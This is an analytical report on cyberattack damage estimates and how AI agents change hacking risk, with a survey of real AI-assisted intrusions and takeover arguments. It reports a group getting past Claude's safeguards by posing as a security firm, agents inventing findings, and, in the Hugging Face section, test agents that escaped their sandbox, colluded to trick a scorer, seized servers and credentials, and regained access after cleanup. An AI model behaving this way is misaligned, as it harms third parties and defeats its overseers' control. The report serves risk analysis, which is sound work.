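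A superintelligent attacker could presumably have written Stuxnet's code with almost no effort. It might also have worked out some of the missing settings from physics and from readings inside the control system, and replaced some of the tests with simulations. How much it could do this way would depend on how much data the plant records. If the plant records little, the attacker has to watch the machinery run, send somebody to ask, or risk an untested attack that may fail and expose the operation.

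### Attacks on electricity supplies

Ukraine's power grid has the longest record of attempts to cause physical effects through computers. Investigators attribute these attacks to Russian state hackers. They also link the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites to Russia but disagree about which group carried it out.

| Date | Target | Power lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three regional companies in Ukraine | About 225,000 customers, for up to six hours | Staff went to substations and restored power by hand |
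| December 2016 | One substation near Kyiv | Part of the city, for about an hour | Staff restored power by hand |
| April 2022 | High-voltage substations in Ukraine | None, according to Ukrainian officials | Defenders stopped the attack in time |
| October 2022 | One Ukrainian substation | An outage of unpublished size | No published details |
| December 2025 | More than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant | None | Farms kept generating while operators repaired remote control |

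In 2015 the attackers spent at least six months inside the companies' networks before they switched anything off. They had almost complete control of the computers, and they also damaged the devices that connect control rooms to substations. The control rooms were still not working fully more than two months later. But the substations themselves still worked, so staff could drive out and restore customers' power within a few hours.

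The 2016 attack used malware written for substations and caused a shorter outage. A later analysis by the industrial security company Dragos suggested that the attackers meant to cause lasting damage to equipment but made a programming mistake. If so, the short outage is weak evidence about how much damage a better programmer could do. Staff cannot switch a broken transformer back on, and replacing a large one can take many months.

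In Poland, the attackers damaged control equipment at many small sites at once, and operators could no longer monitor or control those sites remotely. The wind and solar farms kept generating power because they did not need constant instructions. At the heating plant, which serves almost half a million customers, security software blocked the attempt to wipe the computers. The attackers either did not know how to stop the generators or did not try.

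AI models have since completed a simulated attack that leads to industrial control equipment, so reaching such equipment may soon stop being the hard part. The Polish case suggests that an attacker who has reached it still needs to know which action would cause a lasting outage at that site.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a general explanation for these modest results. Attackers want speed (a short time from planning to effect), intensity (a lot of harm) and control over what the operation does and to whom. He argues that increasing any one of these tends to reduce the other two. According to a summary by Percepticon, a German podcast that interviewed him, fast operations mostly have slight effects and are hard to control, while severe ones, such as those that cause blackouts, are extremely slow and leave time for countermeasures.

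In Lawfare, Maschmeyer calls cyber operations instruments of subversion, meaning that they turn a victim's own systems against the victim. The attacker has to learn, without being noticed, how those systems behave. Rushing makes mistakes and discovery more likely, and a larger effect usually requires more of the system to behave as the attacker expects.

His evidence comes from Russia's operations against Ukraine. The 2015 blackout affected only the companies the attackers had chosen, but it took months to prepare and lasted only hours. Russia launched NotPetya within two to four months of getting the stolen NSA tools. It did far more damage than the blackout, but it spread to at least 65 countries. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk because one computer in its Ukrainian business had the hijacked accounting software. According to Halstead and Righetti, the worm came close to wiping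 all of Maersk's data. A backup server in Ghana escaped only because a power cut had taken it offline.

NotPetya fits the trilemma imperfectly because it was fairly quick and very intense, and lacked only control. A few operations by one country against another are also a small sample. Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that judging such operations to be of limited use ignores several key factors. Bad strategy could also explain the poor results. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Wilde calls Russia's cyber operations in the full-scale war "underwhelming and non-decisive" and thinks the choice of targets is a likely reason. For years Russia attacked civilian infrastructure to wear down popular will, a strategy that rarely works even with bombing.

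More intelligence would probably improve speed the most. An AI system can read a stolen network diagram in seconds and write tools for unfamiliar equipment in hours, which would remove much of the preparation that took Russian teams months. More intelligence would also improve control, since a more careful programmer could have made NotPetya check which country it was in. To foresee every side effect, attackers would still need to know in detail how their victims' businesses depend on one another.

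Intensity seems harder to improve by thinking alone, because it depends on what the equipment can be made to do and how fast people can repair it. But an attacker who wants as much destruction as possible can give up control without losing anything. States have usually had reasons for restraint, such as fear of retaliation or of damage to their own economies. A terrorist group may have none, so the trilemma would constrain it much less.

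### The cost of WannaCry and NotPetya

Halstead and Righetti's estimates of about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya both rest on very little data.

The best source found for NotPetya is a study by Crosignani and colleagues. It identified eight companies outside Ukraine that had reported losses totalling $1.8 billion. It also compared those companies' customers with similar firms unconnected to the attack, and found that the customers had lost about $7.3 billion in revenue. The sum is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

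This estimate could be too high, because a sale that one company loses may go to a rival or happen a month later. It could also be too low, because the study left out governments and every Ukrainian company, although three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine.

Halstead and Righetti also tried another method. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that the worm had cost 0.5 per cent of the country's GDP, or about $560 million. That is about $1,100 for each of 500,000 infected machines. Scaling this cost for richer countries gives a world total of only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary calculations" at the time, so the lower estimate is no more reliable than the higher one.

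The WannaCry estimate is even weaker. Halstead and Righetti start from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, and extend that figure first to the rest of the health service and then to the world. To get an upper limit of about $4 billion, they assume that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya, which did more damage to the machines it reached.

### A catalogue of cyber catastrophes

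In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) gathered published cost estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million and hit many victims. The estimates total about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, compared with about $320 billion in losses from natural disasters in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb the cost of major cyberattacks, and that governments should focus more on fast recovery.

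His sources are poor, as he admits. Many are popular articles listing the worst computer viruses, which give no method and may be copied from one another. Ten of the 24 events have only one estimate, or several identical ones. For Chernobyl, a virus from 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billions", and he picked $1 billion. For the email worm Melissa, he set aside the FBI's $80 million as an outlier and used $1.3 billion. For WannaCry, he used the analytics firm Cyence's estimate of $4 billion, which has become the standard figure through repetition.

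Johansmeyer argues that exaggeration would only strengthen his conclusion, since even the inflated figures are small compared with losses from natural disasters. That is reasonable for past losses, but his catalogue also shows a steep decline, with 82 per cent of the losses occurring between 1998 and 2004. Exaggerated early estimates could explain much of that decline. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in 2003 gave figures for the SoBig worm that ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. If the early estimates were ten times too high and the later ones were right, the average annual loss would have fallen only from about $4 billion up to 2004 to about $3 billion afterwards.

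Past attacks are also weak evidence of how bad an attack could be, because few of the attackers were trying to do as much damage as possible. WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya's makers were aiming at Ukraine. Past damage is a better guide to future damage for floods and earthquakes, because their severity does not depend on anyone's intent.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike, whose software watches business computers for intruders, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 by sending out a faulty update. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

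CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but the crashed machines could not download the correction. In most cases, someone had to restart each machine in a special mode and delete a file. The company reported that 97 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online six days later.

Two analytics firms, Cyence and Parametrix, estimated the cost at $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion respectively. Johansmeyer prefers the lower figure because the higher one conflicts with insurers' estimates of their own losses. However, the Parametrix study covered the 500 largest American companies, so it may have missed many smaller victims.

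These estimates come to about $200 and $640 per machine when divided among 8.5 million machines. NotPetya cost about $15,000 per machine if it infected 664,000 machines and did $10 billion of damage. The CrowdStrike failure affected nearly 13 times as many machines as NotPetya and probably cost less in total.

The CrowdStrike failures cost less per machine than NotPetya mainly because the computers kept their data and their owners knew how to repair them by the end of the day. Nobody was trying to stop the repairs, either. At NotPetya's cost per machine, the same 8.5 million failures would have cost about $128 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because the NotPetya figure includes severe losses at a few large companies, but it shows how much the damage depends on whether victims can recover.

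The update also reached all those machines without exploiting any flaw, because customers had given CrowdStrike permission to change their computers. An attacker who took over such a company's update system could do the same, as Russia did on a smaller scale with SolarWinds. The failure gave customers good reason to install updates in stages, which could let them notice a malicious one before it reached every machine.

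### Worst-case worms

In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had helped to develop the 2002 model of worm growth, estimated that a destructive worm attacking common Windows services could do $50 billion or more in direct damage. They multiplied the number of damaged machines by an average cost per machine. In simplified form, the damage is

*D* = *N* × (*r* + *h* × *w* + *q* × *v*)

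where *N* is the number of machines, *r* the cost of repairing one, *h* the hours of work lost, *w* the value of an hour, *q* the chance that data or hardware are lost for good, and *v* the value of what is lost.

The insurance market Lloyd's used a similar approach in 2019 to estimate the damage from a hypothetical worm that spreads by email and encrypts about 30 million computers. Of the $59 billion in direct losses, $50 billion came from work and sales lost while computers were down, and $8 billion from cleaning up. Losses at suppliers and customers brought the total to $85 billion, or about $2,800 per machine.

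Halstead and Righetti used the Lloyd's scenarios and three rough methods of their own to estimate how much damage the worst versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have done in 2017.

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours, with no kill switch and no patch | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
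| The world replaces 5 per cent of its computers, the share reportedly destroyed in Ukraine | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's three scenarios | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The first method assumes that infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours until the worm has reached all 400 million vulnerable machines, and that damage grows in proportion. Growth would have slowed well before then, as the logistic curve shows, and defenders would have disconnected their networks. The doubling time is also doubtful, because at that rate infections would have grown only 57-fold in seven hours, and WannaCry would have had to start from about 4,000 machines to reach 230,000.

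The third figure, $25 billion, seems to contain a mistake. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at the assumed price of $500 each would cost $50 billion. Even the corrected figure is too low, because it leaves out all lost work.

Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $100 billion in damage. They discount the higher results because damage probably rises more slowly than infections. For example, a company may already have to close after losing a tenth of its computers, so losing the rest adds less damage. Lloyd's also expected tens of millions of infections, far fewer than the number of vulnerable machines. But the worm in its scenario enters each company by email, and a worm that needs no action by users could spread further.

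One estimate puts the damage from a worm attack today at $10 billion to $150 billion. Windows has become harder to attack, and many companies run software that looks for suspicious behaviour and might stop a worm that uses an unknown flaw. Getting past these defences would take a more complex worm, which AI could make easier to build.

### How AI help would change the risk

Halstead and Righetti also tried to estimate what would happen if AI removed the elite-exploit bottleneck. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people who have done unusually well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in the summer of 2025. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered.

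Respondents had to imagine that AI had reached Halstead and Righetti's threshold, at which a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could write an elite exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The table shows the median answers for 2026. The two baseline probabilities follow from the reported 3.5-fold and 3-fold increases.

| Question | Group | No further AI progress | With AI exploit help |
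|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The relative increases are more believable than the dollar amounts. Destructive worms have cost around $1 billion a year on average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the survey's baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. The survey also had so few experts that one or two different answers could have moved the median a lot.

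Their own model gives smaller numbers. For each of the five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, it multiplies the chance that the class is able to launch a destructive worm by the chance that somebody in it is willing to. If the result for class *i* is *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

Multiplying *P* by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage for the year. If the chance were 20 per cent and an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2 billion. In this model, AI help with exploits increases expected damage by between about $1 billion and $10 billion a year.

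The model may understate the danger from lone hackers because it treats all members of a class as equally able. Halstead and Righetti's respondents guessed that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone professionals. Suppose AI enabled a quarter of them to write elite exploits, and 8 per cent of that quarter could do the rest of the work, the share Halstead and Righetti estimate for such hackers without AI help. Then 200 to 2,000 people could launch a destructive worm, and an attack would require only one of them to choose to do so. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

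In the other direction, the model includes no benefit to defenders from AI, although software makers can also use AI to repair flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for the first few weeks or months after a more capable AI model appears, because AI speeds up the development of exploits and repairs more than the installation of repairs. They think the longer-term effect could be to raise or lower the risk.

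They also asked about two ways to release such a model more carefully: keeping it on the developer's servers with safeguards, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before a public release. The median respondent thought either would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be enough, since defenders have so much software to repair.

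All the answers predate Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondents expected AI to reach the imagined level around 2030, a date that Halstead and Righetti now consider too late.

### Losses that the estimates leave out

Both worst-case estimates cover a single worm and include only financial losses. The model also leaves out any attacks after the first major one in a year, because Halstead and Righetti could not tell whether that attack would prompt better defences or encourage imitators. If hundreds of people could launch such worms, a second attack might arrive while companies were still recovering from the first.

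Several attacks at once could do more damage than the same attacks spread over a few years. The CrowdStrike repairs went fairly quickly because electricity, telephones and most other computers still worked. In 2015 Ukrainian staff could reconnect customers because the rest of the grid was running. If attackers took down power, telecommunications and office computers together, each repair would have to wait for others, and technicians and spare equipment would run short. Damage could then rise faster than the number of infected machines, the opposite of what Halstead and Righetti assume.

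Lloyd's has also studied attacks on infrastructure, and its loss estimates for these are much higher than those for worms. Johansmeyer cites figures of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion for a blackout in the north-eastern United States, and $3.5 trillion over five years for an attack on the global financial system. He gives them little credit because they extrapolate so far from past events. The Ukrainian outages lasted hours, which is good reason to doubt the blackout scenario, although none of them involved widespread damage to equipment.

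These totals don't include deaths or injuries. A hospital that loses its computers may have to turn patients away, but the estimates include only its lost income and repair costs. For the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, Johansmeyer uses the $1.6 billion that its owner, UnitedHealth, expected to lose. That figure leaves out losses to hospitals and pharmacies waiting for payment, and harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

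## Attacks by AI agents on real systems

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into real companies and government bodies, usually on a person's instructions but sometimes without any. No known attack by an agent has come close to NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in damage. These cases show which inputs an agent can find without a person supplying them.

### AI as hired labour

The first large case became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of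 the work in the campaign.

If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. But GTG-1002 got into only a few of its targets. Some of Claude's findings were also false, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check them. AI multiplied the amount of work the group could do, but there is no sign that it made any single attempt more likely to succeed.

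Criminals were also using AI by August 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that month, describes an extortion campaign against 17 organisations that relied on Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

Some malware queries a language model while it runs. One example in Google's reports is PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET identified in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Such malware can respond to what it finds, but only while the AI provider leaves the malware's account open.

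In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' use of AI as reaching "industrial-scale application". In the report's main new case, a criminal group had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, and planned to use it against many victims at once. SiliconANGLE reports that the group's mistakes probably spoiled the exploit. Google warned the tool's maker, which released a fix.

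#### Cheaper tools and stolen computing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a much fuller account, covering operations between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to the state espionage group Midnight Blizzard, had agents test the operation's malware against security products and rewrite it until none detected it. Other agents registered web domains, set up servers and sent phishing emails.

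The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied mail from at least eight. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. The operator could easily replace malware, domains and servers, which are used in several stages of an attack. This weakens the argument by Hutchins and colleagues that it is impractical for intruders to rebuild everything after each failure. Defenders can still watch for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to change than a program's code.

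Attackers also became faster. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

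Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen passwords, as intrusions by people often do. One operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Automation made this practical, because no single app was worth a person's time to check.

Attackers also stole *keys* to commercial AI models. A key is a code that lets a company's software send requests to a model and bills them to the company's account. One ShinyHunters operator used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks, and a lone political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The thief gets free computing, and the traffic appears to come from the key's owner.

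Attackers have so far gained access this way only to models that customers already use. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways in, and all failed. Anthropic found no cyberattack that used its strongest models, the Mythos and Fable families, so its cases probably understate what those models would make possible.

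Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual. A broader sample is the 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Anthropic concludes from these accounts that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate AI rather than for their technical skill.

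A good human team could have carried out most of these attacks. The clearest exceptions are in the scale of the search for flaws. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, used an automated process to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in all of 2025. But the group's finds were only suspected flaws, and it takes much more work to confirm a flaw and turn it into a reliable exploit.

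### Agents left to work alone

In the autumn of 2026 researchers found attackers who had delegated almost the entire attack to AI agents. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites from 25 September to mid-October, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

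Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. That is roughly $4 for each site tried and $50 for each one entered. Access brokers typically charge about $700 for an ordinary user's account. Control of a shop's website may well be worth less than a login to a company's network, but the hacker would need to earn an average of only $50 per site entered to cover the token bill.

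TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* suggests that failed attempts took about as long as successful ones. If so, the agents worked about 27,600 hours in three weeks, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. An expert might have needed far fewer hours per site, but a hacker with $5,000 could not have hired enough people to spend a day on each of 1,200 websites.

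The agents were also fairly resourceful. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched public records for related systems, found a control panel, and spent hours working out how to exploit it. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

It is much less clear what the hacker gained. The aim was apparently lasting access to shopping and payment systems for later theft, but Reuters could not establish whether the hacker took any data. The home appliance company SharkNinja said its breached site held only product support information. Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

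A second case involved more valuable systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The operator named the target, put three machines off limits and checked on the agent occasionally. The agent entered through a flaw that Cisco had patched in August, then used flaws made public in 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

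The agent reported reaching millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password. Malbear Labs, the company that found the attack, does not say whether any victim confirmed this. An agent's own report of success is weak evidence, because the agent in the GTG-1002 case invented findings.

In Google's case, the attackers also automated the search for targets' weaknesses. Their system, which Google calls exploit_agent, compared software before and after each new patch, wrote an exploit for the flaw the patch revealed, and launched it automatically. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, and that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. It is unclear how many sites the system entered.

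Exploits produced faster do not always work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days of two fixes to PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. But Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with about 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. This suggests attackers are also getting more working exploits, although better detection could explain part of the rise.

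Governments have also begun to report such attacks. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. As the Polish attack showed, however, attackers who get into an operator's computers still have more to do before they can stop its machinery.

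Researchers found the campaigns by Fagerland's hacker, the telecom attacker and the users of exploit_agent because all three had left their own systems open to the internet. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* mentions the exposed server in Google's case. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from careless attackers. Nobody has counted the more careful ones, who may be doing better.

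### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of 898 known flaws, on two of its models with their usual safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

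The agents got out to cheat on a test, not to make money or do damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that they meant to steal the test's solutions. The METR and Redwood inquiry found a slightly different motive in the agents' written reasoning, which was most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

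The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also collected passwords for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. With that access, a hostile attacker could have done far more harm. But the only customer content the agents opened was five data sets related to the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers the public.

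None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the answer they needed. They kept going because a published paper suggested that the scorer also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not, but the agents could not see that.

#### What the agents had to find for themselves

OpenAI supplied the computers, the models and a very large computing budget, all of which a criminal would have to buy or steal. But the agents gained internet access on their own, and Hugging Face had given them no special way in. They found 14 users' credentials that were already public, discovered new flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and took over an unprotected application on another company's cloud to use as a base. They sent instructions to the captured servers through a public data set on Hugging Face's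 site.

Infrastructure was less of an obstacle for the agents than it is for a botnet's operators. The agents needed relays and a command channel for only a few days, and free public services were enough. They did not have to keep two million devices connected for months or hide every trace leading back to their owner.

The attack was also noisy. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most failed. Even if each action had only a tiny chance of triggering an alert, taking so many made an alert much more likely.

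The copies of the agent divided up the work and shared passwords and tools, but they also got in each other's way. One posted on the message board that another group's traffic was blocking its commands and that the group had ignored requests to pause.

#### What ended the attack

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort its alerts, detected the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused to help because the material looked like an attack, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

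OpenAI took longer to realise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. On 27 June, staff followed an alert to an ExploitGym run using the message board and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI shut the tests down only after another alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own groups of servers.

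Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But the worm copied itself onto its victims' machines, while the agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and controlled the captured servers from there, so OpenAI could stop them all by stopping its tests. It still had to clean up carefully, because agents from a different model had found keys left behind by the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. An attacker that had moved its own model onto other people's hardware, as attempted in the Palisade experiment, would have been much harder to stop.

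### Other attacks from laboratory tests

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached outsiders. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

In another OpenAI test, an agent broke into the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached public and non-public files, according to HuffPost Greece. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

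In all these cases a laboratory paid for the agents' computing and had deliberately directed them towards hacking. The incidents are good evidence that agents can find flaws and move through real networks, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could cover its own costs. None of the agents had to earn money, rent servers under a false name or keep running after its owner tried to shut it down.

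### How far the agents got

The table compares the cases with the best published detail.

| Attack | Inputs supplied | Reach | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | State operators, chosen targets, access to Claude | A few of about 30 targets | Few successes; Anthropic cut off the group |
| Midnight Blizzard-linked spying, 2025–26 | An experienced operator, access to Claude | Mail from at least eight organisations | Anthropic cut off the operator |
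| The campaign Fagerland watched, 2026 | Short instructions, about $5,000 in tokens | More than 100 of over 1,200 websites | Most sites resisted; the attacker exposed the operation |
| Attack on a European telecom, 2026 | A target, a custom agent framework, DeepSeek's model | One provider, perhaps 13 of its customers | Security software blocked some tools |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's computers, models and computing budget | 41 servers, four private code repositories | Hugging Face closed the flaws; OpenAI stopped its tests |

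AI agents have compromised far fewer machines than conventional malware such as WannaCry or Kimwolf. They spend hours on each target, so their attacks resemble human intrusions much more than worms. The important change is that one person can now run a hundred such intrusions at once.

AI agents have moved through networks at an impressive speed, but not one beyond human ability. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over its simulated company network. Hundreds of agents took 13 hours at Hugging Face, which is only moderately faster. Another attack went from one token to control of a company's cloud in three hours, which is faster still, but it began with a valid login.

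The longest of these intrusions with a published length lasted a little over two weeks, whereas some of Volt Typhoon's lasted at least five years. The difference is weak evidence of how long agents can maintain an intrusion, because capable agents have not existed for long and the stealthiest may still be in systems undetected.

Agents have done best when measured by the value of the systems they entered, which include those of government bodies, drone makers and critical infrastructure operators. Income is the hardest measure to judge. Before attacking the AI companies, the Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, but Anthropic does not say that anyone paid.

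## What superhuman intelligence could and could not change

AI agents have so far broken into networks using skills that good human teams also have. No superintelligent attacker exists, so nobody can test how much further one would get. But the arguments on each side rest on assumptions that people can state exactly and partly check.

### The case for a nearly unlimited attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Hacking would let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and escape from the people who control it.

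Bostrom defines an AI as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with a hacking superpower would therefore beat the world's defenders, and any AI systems they use, almost by definition. Whether one AI could ever get that far ahead is an open question.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans enormously powerful, but Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. A superintelligent computer might have as much power over people as a person has over a mouse, or only as much as an elephant has over a mouse.

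Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI could defeat humanity even without superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number is equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent computers to run more copies.

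In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to the best chess program. The comparison works if the contest depends mainly on thinking. But chess gives both players the same pieces and shows them the whole board, and a champion who starts with only a king and a few pawns will lose to an ordinary club player.

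In the scenario *AI 2027*, people give the AI the means to act in the world. As dkalish describes it in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the United States and China see how valuable superintelligence is and set up special economic zones to remove obstacles that would slow its spread.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that warnings about superintelligence rarely explain how it would cause large-scale damage. They are more worried about military hacking agents well short of superintelligence. They point out that a robot weapon that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself and keep attacking. The difference is real, but software still needs computers and electricity, which the victims provide in a botnet.

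### Four premises

Applied to computer networks, the case needs four premises:

1. Software has plenty of flaws.
2. The attacker finds them faster than defenders repair them.
3. Access to computers brings in money and more computing power.
4. Control of computers brings control of much else, such as power stations, factories and the people who run them.

The first two look much more plausible than they did a few years ago. Better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, and by November 2026 maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The third is true of human criminals, who steal billions in cryptocurrency and run AI agents on stolen accounts, but no AI is known to have supported itself this way. The fourth has the least support. In 2015, hackers had almost complete control of Ukrainian power companies' computers but cut the electricity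 for only a few hours.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. But an attacker can do enormous harm without all four. A worm that wipes millions of computers needs neither an income nor any knowledge of machinery, so the first two premises might be enough.

### The case for limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence a "slippery" concept and split it into capability, which is what an AI system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the power even when AI is extremely capable.

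Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, applies this view to hacking. Fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. But they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the systems they tested.

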